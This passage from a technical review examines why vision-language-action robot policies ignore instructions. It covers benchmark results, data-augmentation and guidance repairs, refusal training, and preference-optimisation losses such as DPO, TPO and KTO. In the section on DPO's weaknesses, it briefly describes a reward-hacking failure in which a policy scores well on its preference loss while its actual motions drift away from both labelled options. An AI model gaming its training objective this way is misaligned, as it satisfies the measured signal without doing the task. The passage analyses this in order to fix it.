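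Some of these failures involve vision rather than language. When the objects move, the instruction stays the same, so a robot that reaches for the old position has failed to use its cameras properly. On the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded at least 88% of the time on four and never on the other six. When the task changes, the robot must follow new words and produce a new motion, and the success rate doesn't show which of these went wrong. The grounding rate in LIBERO-CF separates the two problems better.

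On LIBERO-Goal, the three policies succeeded with reworded instructions 93% to 98% of the time, while a policy without language reaches only about 10%, so the policies must have used the words to choose among the ten tasks. Zhou and colleagues also treat the high scores on reworded instructions as a sign of memorization, which is plausible where the scene reveals the task, but not on LIBERO-Goal.

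### LIBERO-Plus: how much rewording matters

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change: object layout, camera position, the arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. Success rates fell most when the camera position or the arm's starting pose changed. For example, π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a new camera position. A memorized motion can still work when the wording, lighting, background or image noise changes, if the robot still recognizes the scene. It is less likely to work when the arm starts elsewhere or the target moves.

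The new wordings are harder than those in LIBERO-PRO. Some add irrelevant chatter, and others replace a name with a description, so that a plate becomes "the flat surface used for holding food". The new wordings lowered success by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. Fei and colleagues suspected that the models relied little on language, so they replaced the target in LIBERO-Object instructions with another object in the scene. Success fell almost to zero. In the examples they show, the robot performed the original task, such as picking up the alphabet soup when the instruction named the butter.

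OpenVLA-OFT completed 99.0% of the reworded tasks in the LIBERO-Object suite but 53.2% of those in LIBERO-Goal. Seven of the ten models had their lowest language score on LIBERO-Goal. Rewording does little harm when the image reveals the task, but much more when the robot needs the instruction to know what to do.

When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, its success rate dropped sharply only on LIBERO-Long, but the later *When Vision Overrides Language* measured 85.0% success on Long and 10.0% on Goal. The later numbers are more believable because, without an instruction, no policy can identify which of the ten Goal tasks to perform, and *LangForce* found the same pattern.

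The mix of suites also affects how newer scores should be read. Of the 1,537 language tests in LIBERO-Plus, 410 come from LIBERO-Goal. An image-only policy that solved a tenth of the LIBERO-Goal tests and all the others would score 76%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% on the language tests, so its policy must use the instruction at least some of the time. OpenVLA-OFT's 79.5% is only 3.5 points above what an image-only policy could score.

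### Instructions about how to move

The tests so far measure whether a robot performs the right task. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots follow instructions about how to perform it, such as which end of a carrot to grasp. They ran five models on a simulated WidowX arm. Three were general VLAs (π0, InternVLA-M1 and QwenGR00T), and two were designed to improve instruction following (InstructVLA and LangForce).

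In the offline test, the researchers collected 684 failed attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a vision-language model, watched each failure and wrote a correction of one or two sentences, such as moving the gripper further right before closing it. Of 50 corrections checked, 44 identified the true cause of the failure. The robot then started again from the same position with the correction added to its instruction. For comparison, the researchers tried a correction that gave the opposite advice, a neutral sentence, and a plain retry with new random noise.

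| Second attempt | Success |
|---|---|
| Plain retry | 20.9% |
| Neutral sentence added | 19.7% |
| Correction added | 10.2% |
| Inverted correction added | 8.2% |

Good corrections halved the success rate compared with a plain retry and did only slightly better than opposite corrections. Random noise doesn't explain this, because corrections succeeded only 10.8% of the time even when they used the same new noise as the retry. The content of the corrections must have changed the robots' behavior, since the neutral sentence did little harm, but the change wasn't useful. In a comparison of the paths under opposite corrections, the gripper moved in the requested direction in 53.5% of cases, where chance is about 50%.

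The online test was closer to normal use. Another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, monitored the robot and could add advice every eight steps. When it gave advice only after detecting a failure, average success changed little, from 69.4% to 68.2% for the general models and from 62.8% to 61.5% for the other two. When it gave an instruction at every check, success fell to 56.5% and 45.8%, respectively. Some of this advice may have been wrong, so the offline test is stronger evidence.

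### Which causes fit the failures

A lack of negative examples could explain why robots repeat familiar tasks, but so could too few instructions per scene, too few language tokens compared with image tokens, or damage to the pretrained language model during robot training.

The best-supported cause of cloned robots ignoring their instructions is training data with too few instructions per scene. *When Vision Overrides Language* tests a version of OpenVLA-OFT that is a single network trained on all four LIBERO suites. On LIBERO-Object, it succeeds 98.4% of the time with an instruction and 98.2% without one. On LIBERO-Goal, it succeeds 97.9% of the time with an instruction and 10.0% without one. Both results come from the same network, trained with the same loss and no negative examples, but only Goal pairs one scene with ten instructions. Positive examples can therefore be enough to make a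 policy use language.

A cloned policy may learn only a narrow use of its instructions. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) found that altered instructions on LIBERO-Goal tend to trigger other demonstrated tasks instead of the requested one. The instruction seems to select a stored behavior. In a LIBERO-Object test, the policy chose the wrong object but still followed it with the gripper after it moved, so the robot was not simply replaying a fixed motion. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) goes further and argues that shortcuts from the instruction override what the robot sees. This would fit the LIBERO-PRO trials in which an object moved and the instruction stayed the same.

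Experiments that changed the training data support the same conclusion. In the real-robot scenes with cups, *When Vision Overrides Language* trained π0.5 with zero, one or two demonstrations of each less common task. Across four such tasks, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with no demonstrations, 8 with one and 22 with two. The demonstrations also taught the robot the required motions, so the results don't isolate the effect of the instructions.

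Park and colleagues kept the recorded motions but added to each segment's instruction a sentence describing how the arm was moving. They trained all five model families on these data, which included no actions marked as wrong, and trained controls the same way on the original instructions. The gripper moved in the requested direction in 84.4% of cases, compared with 52.7% for the controls.

This gain did not extend to less familiar advice. In one new test, the robot had to approach a carrot from a particular side because an invisible barrier blocked the other. The retrained models succeeded in 25 attempts, but each time the gripper passed over the barrier instead of taking the instructed route. They also did no better than chance when told which end of the carrot to grasp. The added sentences mostly described directions of motion and rarely mentioned such details. Park and colleagues note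 that they varied both the content of the instructions and how often the instructions changed during an episode, so they can't say which helped.

Scenes with only one task also occur outside LIBERO. *LangGap* (2026) attributes ignored instructions to the benchmark's usual pairing of one layout with one task, and *LangForce* found a similar problem in BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two large collections of real-robot demonstrations. Policies trained on them reached a similar loss with and without language, so the instruction added little information about the action, as the analysis of the cloning loss predicts. However, averaging the loss over all time steps could hide a few moments when the instruction matters.

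A VLA typically receives dozens of language tokens and hundreds or thousands of image tokens. *When Vision Overrides Language* suggests that this imbalance may give the words too little influence, but does not test the idea. The imbalance alone cannot make a model ignore its instructions, because the same network uses the instruction well on LIBERO-Goal. Park and colleagues compared the attention (a network's internal weighting of its inputs) given to each word of a correction with that given to each word of the original instruction. The ratio ranged from 0.41 to 1.03, and even the models with the highest ratios did not clearly benefit from corrections. The ratio left out image tokens, so it does not measure the balance between images and words. A direct test would vary the number of image tokens and keep the data fixed.

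Long training on robot actions can make a pretrained model forget some of what it knew. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) names this as a cause of weak generalization, along with having only one instruction per trajectory. InstructVLA is designed to preserve the original model's understanding of images and text, yet its gripper moved in the requested direction only 56.0% of the time. Training on the added sentences raised this to 80.2%, so preserving the language model was not enough for this kind of instruction. The result doesn't settle whether forgetting contributes to the failures on LIBERO-CF, which measures something different. There, π0.5 touched the named object in 68.5% of CF-Spatial attempts once the usual object was gone, so it had probably kept much of its ability to match words to objects.

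The training procedure can also matter, as Xu and colleagues found when they added language only in a second stage. *When Vision Overrides Language* reports that fine-tuning π0.5 with instructions randomly deleted from the training examples made it worse at following them. On CF-Spatial, the resulting policy touched the named object in 9.5% of attempts, compared with 39.3% for the standard version, even though the new policy also ran with Counterfactual Action Guidance, a method that otherwise improved grounding.

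Most of the policies in these tests learned only from demonstrations, so comparing them can't show how much negative examples would help. Kondoh and colleagues address this more directly by testing CounterAlign on LIBERO-PRO. One of the ten models in *LIBERO-Plus*, RIPT-VLA, did learn from failure. It starts from OpenVLA-OFT and adds reinforcement learning that rewards only success. It scored 80.1% on reworded instructions in the first round of tests, slightly below OpenVLA-OFT's 81.5%. This is weak evidence against negative signals in general, because their effect depends on which mistakes the robot makes during training. If RIPT-VLA practiced only the original LIBERO tasks, then in a scene with one task, completing that task always earned the reward. Its failures there would have taught it to avoid poor grasps and missed placements, but not to avoid completing the wrong task.

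## Repairs that need no negative examples

If robots ignore instructions mainly because each training scene comes with only one task, correct examples of other tasks in the same scenes should help, and nothing needs to be labeled as wrong. Researchers have generated such examples with AI models, collected corrections from people, and recorded demonstrations of refusals. Another method keeps the training data unchanged and changes how the trained policy computes its actions.

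### CAST: new instructions for old recordings

Glossop and colleagues designed CAST (Counterfactual Augmentation with Synthetic Trajectories) to give each recorded scene several tasks. Take a recording in which a wheeled robot turns right into a hallway. CAST processes it in five steps:

1. A simple program cuts the recording into segments wherever the robot's heading changes sharply, and labels each segment with a basic command such as "turn right" or "go forward". The boundaries are decision points, where the robot could have done something else.
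2. At a decision point, a vision-language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) receives the image and the original instruction. It proposes another instruction that fits the scene, such as going to the door on the left.
3. The same model picks the basic command that would start this new task, here "turn left".
4. A small policy turns the image and the basic command into a chunk of eight motion steps.
5. The new instruction and its motions join the dataset as an alternative ending. A 3-billion-parameter VLA then trains on everything by ordinary behavior cloning.

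The small policy in step 4 avoids the vision shortcut because the program derives the basic commands from the motion. "Turn left" goes with a left turn whatever the image shows, so the policy cannot do well without using the command.

Glossop and colleagues tested the trained VLA on 27 instructions in an office hallway, a kitchen area and a park, with five attempts each. They compared it with a policy trained on the same recordings without the alternative endings. They report an improvement of 27%, but their results for the individual instructions add up to an improvement of 33 percentage points, from 23 successes in 135 attempts without CAST to 68 with it. CAST helped most with instructions such as "move along the white wall", where successes rose from 2 to 27 in 45 attempts. It did worse on two instructions to pass a pillar on a given side, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts while the comparison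 policy succeeded in all 10.

For robot arms, 500,000 alternative instructions and actions were generated from the 60,000 recordings in BridgeData V2. The test had six tasks, with ten attempts at each.

| Scene | Standard training | With CAST |
|---|---|---|
| No distractor objects | 32 of 60 | 35 of 60 |
| Distractor objects present | 19 of 60 | 35 of 60 |

(The last figure is the published total. The six individual results add up to 32.)

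CAST made little difference when the scene revealed the task but a large difference when it didn't, which suggests that the arm learned to use its instructions better. But the CAST policies also trained on many more examples, and no control policy trained on the same number of extra examples of the original tasks.

The method also depends on the accuracy of its labeling model. Eleven people checked 440 labels and judged about 70% of the alternative instructions and 60% of the descriptions of what the robot had actually done to be correct. Some alternative endings would have led to a collision, yet cloning treats them all as correct.

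CAST also generates motions without generating images of where they lead, so the policy never trains on what comes after an alternative ending. This may be one reason the robot often failed to resume its task after avoiding a person. Glossop and colleagues suggest slow computation as another possible reason. When someone walked in front of the robot in six hallway tasks, success fell from 63% to 37% in the morning and from 63% to 43% at night.

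### Counterfactual Action Guidance

*When Vision Overrides Language* offers a repair that needs no new demonstrations. Counterfactual Action Guidance computes two action chunks, one with the instruction and one from the images alone, and exaggerates the difference between them:

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + w\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

Here $a_{\text{cond}}$ is the action with the instruction, $a_{\text{uncond}}$ is the action without it, and $w$ sets the strength. With $w = 1$, the formula returns the policy's ordinary action.

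Suppose the robot usually takes a cup on its right, and the instruction now names a cup on its left. Positive numbers mean motion to the right. The image-only action is 0.40, and the instruction lowers it to 0.10, so the robot still heads right. With $w = 1.5$, the action becomes 0.40 + 1.5 × (0.10 − 0.40) = −0.05, and the robot starts to move left. If the instruction had no effect, both actions would be 0.40 and no value of $w$ would change the result.

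The training-free version gets the image-only action by giving the same policy an empty instruction. The other version fine-tunes a separate policy without instructions, which gives a cleaner estimate of that action. The table shows the results, in percent, for π0.5 on the new instructions of LIBERO-CF.

| Version | Touched the new object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
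| No guidance | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| Training-free | 40.5 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| Separate vision-only policy | 46.3 | 21.7 | 36.2 |

Guidance was better at preventing the old task than at producing the new one. With the separate policy, old-task completions fell by 24.7 points, while new-task completions rose by 8.5. OpenVLA-OFT, which hardly responded to the new instructions, improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%, even with $w = 3$.

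On the real robot arm, guidance with the separate policy raised the grounding rate by 9.4 points and success by 17.2 points on average. The results for the three cups improved less. When the instruction named the left cup, the robot still took the middle one in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 8 before. When the instruction named the right cup, this error fell from 7 attempts to 5.

The researchers also added guidance to their test with zero, one or two demonstrations of each less common task. The table gives the successes in 40 attempts.

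| Demonstrations per task | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 30 |

One demonstration with guidance worked about as well as two without it. With no demonstrations, all eight successes came from a single task, because guidance can't supply a skill the policy lacks. Guidance also increased the time to compute a chunk from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and the separate policy nearly doubled the memory needed.

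Strengthening the whole effect of an instruction can be a mistake when an object has moved. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* found that the instruction influences π0.5 through two routes. One helps the policy find the named object in the image, and the other sends the arm to where that object was during training. In 200 attempts with moved objects, the gripper closed on the right object 29 times. Blocking the first route reduced this to 0, and blocking the second raised it to 64.

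The researchers therefore strengthened the first route and suppressed the second. This raised the success rate on LIBERO-PRO's object tasks with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% without any training.

### Corrections in situations the robot reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in 2011. A policy trained by ordinary cloning controls the robot, sometimes sharing control with the expert in early rounds. The expert then labels each situation the robot encountered with the action they would have taken. The policy trains again on the new and earlier examples together, and the cycle repeats.

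Labeling motor commands after the fact is awkward for people, who normally steer by watching the arm respond. In human-gated DAgger, a person watches the robot, takes over when an attempt starts to go wrong, steers the arm back on course, and then returns control. Only the actions during the takeover become new training examples.

The training loss is the same as in cloning, but DAgger averages it over different situations:

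$$ L_{\text{DAgger}} = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim d_{\pi}}\big[-\log \pi(a^* \mid o,\ell)\big]$$

Here $a^*$ is the expert's action, and $d_{\pi}$ is the set of situations the policy reaches, weighted by how often it reaches them. Ordinary cloning averages over the situations the expert reaches instead. The human-gated variant covers only the part of $d_{\pi}$ where a person steps in, plus the recovery that follows.

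Every label is still a correct action, but the policy's mistakes now determine which situations appear in the data. If the gripper tends to drift two centimeters left, toward a full glass, the dataset gains images of the gripper in that position, each paired with a motion to the right. The policy learns to recover from the drift even though no label marks it as wrong.

Recovery can matter more than avoiding the first error. The policy in the earlier example never recovered from its first error and spent, on average, about 5 of 100 steps off course. If corrections teach it to recover within three steps, that average falls to about 0.3, even though it errs just as often.

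Corrections can also improve instruction following. If the robot reaches for the mug after a request for the bowl, the person can steer it to the bowl, which adds a second task to that scene. Unlike CAST, this also records real images of what follows. However, it takes human time and works only if someone thinks to ask for the bowl. Cloning the corrections also doesn't use the person's judgment that the robot's last few motions were bad.

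### Demonstrating refusal

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) lists cases in which a robot should decline to act, such as when an object is missing, the action is physically impossible or the task is already done.

Ordinary cloning data contain no examples of a robot declining to act. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete. Some teams also delete steps where the arm stands still, as Cowling did to stop his robot from freezing at the start.

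Jang and colleagues gave six policies an empty instruction in LIBERO-Goal scenes, with 200 attempts each. Every policy moved in every attempt, and five of the six completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of attempts. Two versions of GR00T N1.7 also completed some task in 61% and 73% of attempts after impossible commands such as "eat the cream cheese". When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from a scene, the robot still tried to grasp it where it usually stood.

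Cloning can teach refusal if the training data present it as the correct answer. Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What?*, trained a model called IVA on simulated tasks that included requests for absent objects, some plausible and some absurd, such as "open the top elephant". The correct response to these requests was a sentence rejecting or correcting them.

According to its project page, *IVA* detected 100% of the plausible false requests and 97.78% of the absurd ones. It completed 42.67% of feasible tasks, compared with 38.67% for the baseline. Each completion rate has a margin of error of about eight points, so the results show no drop on feasible tasks but don't rule out a small one. The size of the improvement in detection over the baselines is less clear, since it is 58.89% in the published abstract of *Do What?* and 97.56% in the preprint.

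A robot can also be trained to refuse by staying still. Jang and colleagues replaced the instruction in 15% of training examples with empty, neutral or random text, and set the target action to no motion. Given such inputs, three policies trained this way completed no tasks in 1,800 attempts, while a control policy completed tasks in 60.5% to 63.0% of attempts. On normal instructions, the three policies had success rates of 91.5% to 95.0%, compared with 92.5% for the control, so the training did not clearly reduce performance. However, the arm often drifted slowly because tiny motions added up.

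These policies had learned to recognize meaningless text, but not to check whether the object named in a normal-sounding instruction was present. When the object was absent, they still completed some task in 66% to 70% of attempts, about as often as the control.

In *Leap-VLA*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on LIBERO-Goal scenes paired with instructions that named absent objects, with no motion as the target. They call these examples negatives, but each one teaches a correct action. Before this training, the policy handled objects in nearly every attempt with a mismatched instruction. Afterward, the robot moved in about 41% of video frames from such attempts, and the result was similar for mismatches that were not in the training data. It still completed all 20 feasible attempts.

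Training the model to also write a short description of the scene cut the motion to 0% of frames. With this extra training at full weight, the robot completed only 6 of 20 feasible attempts. At one-twentieth of that weight, it completed all 20, though 20 attempts are too few to rule out a small drop in the completion rate.

Refusal data can also create a shortcut. Yang and colleagues also trained a checker to decide whether the robot should move. In the first version, every refusal came from the LIBERO-Goal scenes and every acceptance from other scenes. The checker learned to recognize the scene and blocked every attempt, including the feasible ones. After the team added feasible instructions for the same scenes, the checker blocked 166 of 180 mismatched attempts and allowed all 20 feasible ones. This part of the method resembles contrastive training because the checker learns from pairs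 labeled as mismatched.

A robot has more difficulty learning to decline a task when a single image can't show that the object is missing. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *VLN-NF* that a navigation robot trained on demonstrations may report "not found" before it has searched the room, because the demonstrations contain no clear signal that a search is finished. Refusal is also hard to measure, because a robot that leaves an impossible task undone may simply fail at every task. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) therefore pairs each impossible task with a feasible version and counts a refusal only if the robot can complete the feasible one.

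### Replacing an action or penalizing it

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, compared training on demonstrated alternatives with training on penalties. They prohibited certain simulated LIBERO tasks. The original OpenVLA-OFT policy began each prohibited task, and a retrained policy took over partway through. Their method, SAFI, trains the policy to hold its position at every moment of the prohibited task while it continues to imitate the permitted tasks. The table shows the percentage of attempts with each outcome.

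| Training method | Completed the prohibited task | Physical incident, such as a dropped object | Commands at the controller's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 99.7 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| Penalty on the prohibited actions | 12.2 | 16.3 | 100.0 |
| The same penalty, plus imitation of permitted tasks | 11.7 | 27.5 | 99.4 |
| Negative preference optimization, plus imitation of permitted tasks | 31.9 | 19.9 | 46.9 |
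| Imitation of returning to the start position | 11.6 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| Imitation of holding still (SAFI) | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The penalties made the prohibited task less common, but they gave the policy no other action to aim for, and its commands often reached the controller's limit. SAFI only slightly reduced success on permitted tasks, from 99.2% to 96.9% on LIBERO-Spatial and from 94.2% to 93.1% on LIBERO-Object.

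The choice of alternative also mattered. Training the robot to return to its start position prevented the prohibited task about as often as the simple penalties did, but with fewer incidents. The evidence comes from one model, with one training run per method, on tasks chosen because the robot could safely stop them by holding still.

Holding still would be the wrong choice for a robot gripping an unstable object. The robot may need to put the object down first, and someone would then have to demonstrate that motion. CAST, DAgger and refusal training have the same requirement. They can replace a wrong action with a right one without any negative label, but only if a person or a model can supply the right action for that situation.

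## Training on pairs of better and worse actions

In the SAFI tests, penalties on prohibited actions didn't show the robot what to do instead. A preference pair does show this, because training can move the policy away from the worse action and toward the better one. A person can pick the better action even if it is imperfect or they couldn't perform it themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to compare two texts than to write an expert one.

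They designed this method, DPO, for language models. Robot researchers have since adapted it, with mixed results.

### From choices to a loss

DPO starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard description of how people choose between two options. Each option has a hidden reward $r$, and only the difference in reward affects the choice:

$$P(A^w \succ A^l) = \sigma\big(r(A^w) - r(A^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

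$A^w$ is the better action and $A^l$ is the worse one. People choose each action half the time if the two rewards are equal, and choose $A^w$ 88% of the time if its reward is higher by 2.

The older way to use such choices has two steps. Developers train a separate reward model on them, then use reinforcement learning to find a policy with a high reward that stays close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference is usually the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The quantity to maximize is

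$$\mathbb{E}[r(A)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ sets how costly it is to move away from the reference. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(A) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)\, e^{r(A)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. With $\beta = 1$, the example of the mug and the glass looks like this:

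| | By the handle | By the rim | Knock over the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Reward | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Best policy | 65.7% | 32.8% | 1.5% |

Behavior cloning reduced the probability of the harmless rim grasp more than that of the accident. Training on pairs makes only the accident rare and keeps the two good grasps in the same proportion to each other.

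In practice $Z$ is too expensive to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer or action. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(A) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} + \beta \log Z$$

The term with $Z$ is the same for both actions in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the log-ratio between the policy and the reference, which acts as an implicit reward. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss:

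$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(A^w \mid o,\ell)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A^w \mid o,\ell)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(A^l \mid o,\ell)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A^l \mid o,\ell)}\right)\right]$$

Training on this loss needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Its gradient, with $\hat r$ for the implicit reward including the factor $\beta$, is

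$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(A^l) - \hat r(A^w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A^w) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A^l)\big)\Big]$$

The last bracket makes the better action more likely and the worse one less likely. The factor before it is close to 1 when the policy ranks the pair incorrectly by a wide margin, and close to 0 when it does so correctly by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, their language model degenerated.

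The next table compares one DPO step with the cloning step shown earlier. Both start from the same probabilities and use a step size of 1. The DPO pair ranks the grasp by the handle above the accident.

| | By the handle | By the rim | Knock over the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| After one cloning step | 74.1% | 18.4% | 7.5% |
| After one DPO step (β = 1) | 73.3% | 22.2% | 4.5% |

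The DPO step raises the score of the handle grasp by 0.5, lowers the score of the accident by 0.5, and leaves the score of the rim grasp unchanged. The rim grasp loses probability only because the three probabilities must sum to one. Among the actions that differ from the expert's, the accident's share falls from 25% to 17%, whereas the cloning step raised it from 25% to 29%.

In tests on text with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the older reinforcement learning method at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding a dialogue. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) describes DPO as the foundation of modern preference methods. There is also a version for ranking more than two answers, but developers use it far less, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

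### Only the difference counts

The main weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy gives both actions in a pair a probability of 10%. These two outcomes have the same loss:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the better action | +2 | −3 |
| Log-ratio of the worse action | −3 | −8 |
| Probability of the better action | 73.9% | 0.5% |
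| Probability of the worse action | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| Probability of everything else | 25.6% | 99.5% |
| DPO loss | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

In the bad outcome, the better action is about 20 times less likely than before training, and the policy almost always takes an action that nobody has labeled as good or bad. *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a form of reward hacking, because the policy ranks the two actions very well while the robot's motions drift far from both.

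In the three-action example, a DPO step always makes the better action more likely, because it adjusts each score separately. In a neural network, a step can make the better action less likely. The two motions in a pair are often nearly the same, such as two grasps a centimeter apart, so a weight change that makes the worse one less likely can easily do the same to the better one. This coupling can also make both options more likely, as Hong and colleagues saw when training only on preferred answers made the rejected ones more likely too.

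DPO also needs the probability of each action, which a flow-matching policy doesn't directly give. Wu and colleagues use the flow-matching loss as a stand-in. If the network predicts the velocities toward a chunk accurately, the policy is likely to generate that chunk. The implicit reward becomes

$$r_\theta(A) = \frac{\beta}{2}\big(\ell_{\text{ref}}(A) - \ell_\theta(A)\big)$$

where $\ell_\theta(A)$ is the policy's average squared error on the chunk, over random noise and times, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}(A)$ is the same for the reference. Take their setting of $\beta = 3.5$ and let both chunks in a pair start with an error of 0.50. If the error on the better chunk falls to 0.30, its reward is +0.35. If the error on the worse chunk rises to 0.90, its reward is −0.70.

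With this stand-in, the better chunk's reward can't exceed 0.875 in this example, because a squared error can't fall below zero. The worse chunk's reward has no lower limit, because the error can grow indefinitely. Once the policy has learned the better chunk, it can widen the gap between the two rewards only by predicting increasingly wrong velocities for the worse one. This can also make its predictions worse for motions the robot needs.

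### Why robot actions are hard to pair

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, name two obstacles to using preference training on robots. One is that the standard DPO procedure samples two answers to the same prompt from a language model, but a robot that has knocked over a glass can't return to the moment before and try another action. The other comes from splitting motions into tokens.

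Putting every object back in place solves only part of the problem, because a second or two into two attempts from the same starting position, the gripper is in a different place in each. Moving left may then be right in one attempt and wrong in the other, so the actions taken at that point no longer form a pair.

### Ranking whole attempts

An early answer was to compare attempts as wholes. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, pair a better and a worse attempt that start from the same initial state. Their loss, trajectory-wise preference optimization (TPO), has the same form as DPO but adds up the log-ratios of all the actions in an attempt $\zeta$:

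$$S(\zeta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t,\ell) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid o_t,\ell)\big]$$

No person has to rank the attempts. One round of training works as follows:

1. A fine-tuned OpenVLA policy makes many attempts at each task.
2. A vision-language model divides the task into stages and marks key points in the image. A language model then writes cost functions for each stage, which can penalize collisions or wasted motion.
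3. A program scores each attempt by combining these costs, whether the attempt succeeded, and the log-probability that the policy itself gives to the attempt.
4. The program pairs each of the best $m$ attempts with each of the worst $m$, which gives $m^2$ pairs, and the policy trains on them.

The improved policy then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

In tests on 28 real-robot tasks, the preference-trained policy had an average success rate of 52.3%, compared with 33.3% for OpenVLA after SFT alone. On LIBERO the gain was only 2.7 points. With cost functions written for safety or speed, Zhang and colleagues also reduced collisions by 44% and the number of steps by 11%. The SFT policy had not trained on the robot's extra attempts, so these gains combine the effects of preference labels and more data.

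Including the policy's own log-probability in the score is questionable because it favors whatever the policy already tends to do, which may include doing the wrong task. It also favors short attempts, since each additional step normally adds a negative number. The success term has to outweigh both effects.

Summing over the whole attempt also spreads the training signal across every action. Suppose two attempts have 100 steps each and the failed one went wrong at step 60. TPO pushes down the probability of all 100 actions in the failed attempt, including the 59 before the mistake. With $\beta = 1$, a total gap of 5 reduces the loss to 0.0067. Shifting the log-probability of every action by 0.025, up in the better attempt and down in the failed one, produces that gap. This changes each action's probability by only about 2.5%, so the mistake remains almost as likely as before. If the early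 steps of the two attempts are nearly identical, the upward and downward pushes on them largely cancel, but the loss still doesn't show which of the remaining steps caused the failure.

### Labels that need no partner

Xia and colleagues label individual actions instead of using pairs. They have a person supervise the robot, as in human-gated DAgger, but also label the policy's last 10 actions before each takeover as undesirable and all other actions as desirable. Those 10 actions span half a second in their real-robot data, which was recorded at 20 commands per second.

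The loss comes from Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method for texts that people have rated individually as good or bad. Training maximizes the value

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma(r - z_0) & \text{for a desirable action} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma(z_0 - r) & \text{for an undesirable action} \end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the action's log-ratio to the reference policy, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained and reference policies, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are weights. Each action is compared with $z_0$ instead of with a paired action, so a larger drop in a bad action's probability can't compensate for a drop in a good one's. The downward push on a bad action also weakens as the action becomes unlikely. Once its log-ratio is 5 below $z_0$, the push is less than 3% of its strength at $z_0$.

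The weights address the second obstacle, that a token-based policy treats neighboring bins as unrelated. Let $w$ be one example's share of the total distance, within a training batch, between predicted and recorded motions. Xia and colleagues set

$$\lambda_D = 1 - e^{-\beta_D w}, \qquad \lambda_U = e^{-\beta_U w}$$

where $\beta_D$ and $\beta_U$ are constants. A desirable action gets more weight when the policy's prediction is far from it, and an undesirable action gets more weight when the prediction is close to it. Suppose a failed grasp moved the gripper forward by 0.30 and the policy now predicts 0.31. The two values can fall into different bins, but the motions are almost the same, so the weight stays high.

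Xia and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on four simulated tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark and collected 50 supervised attempts per task. The table shows average success rates.

| Training method | Learns from bad actions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | no | 40.5% |
| DAgger | no | 39.0% |
| Cloning with extra weight on human corrections | no | 39.5% |
| DPO with artificial bad actions | yes | 37.0% |
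| TPO | yes | 41.5% |
| KTO | yes | 44.5% |
| KTO with reweighting (full method) | yes | 48.0% |

(The published average for KTO is 43.5%, but its four task results average 44.5%.)

Every individual result is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 test attempts per task. With so few attempts, the difference between two methods typically varies by about five points by chance, so most of these rankings are uncertain. A real-robot test is more convincing. The robot had to fit a square piece onto a peg, and each policy had 20 attempts in the familiar setting and 20 each with a changed position, background or color. The full method succeeded in 45 of 80 attempts, compared with 36 for TPO, 25 for the starting policy and 22 for DAgger.

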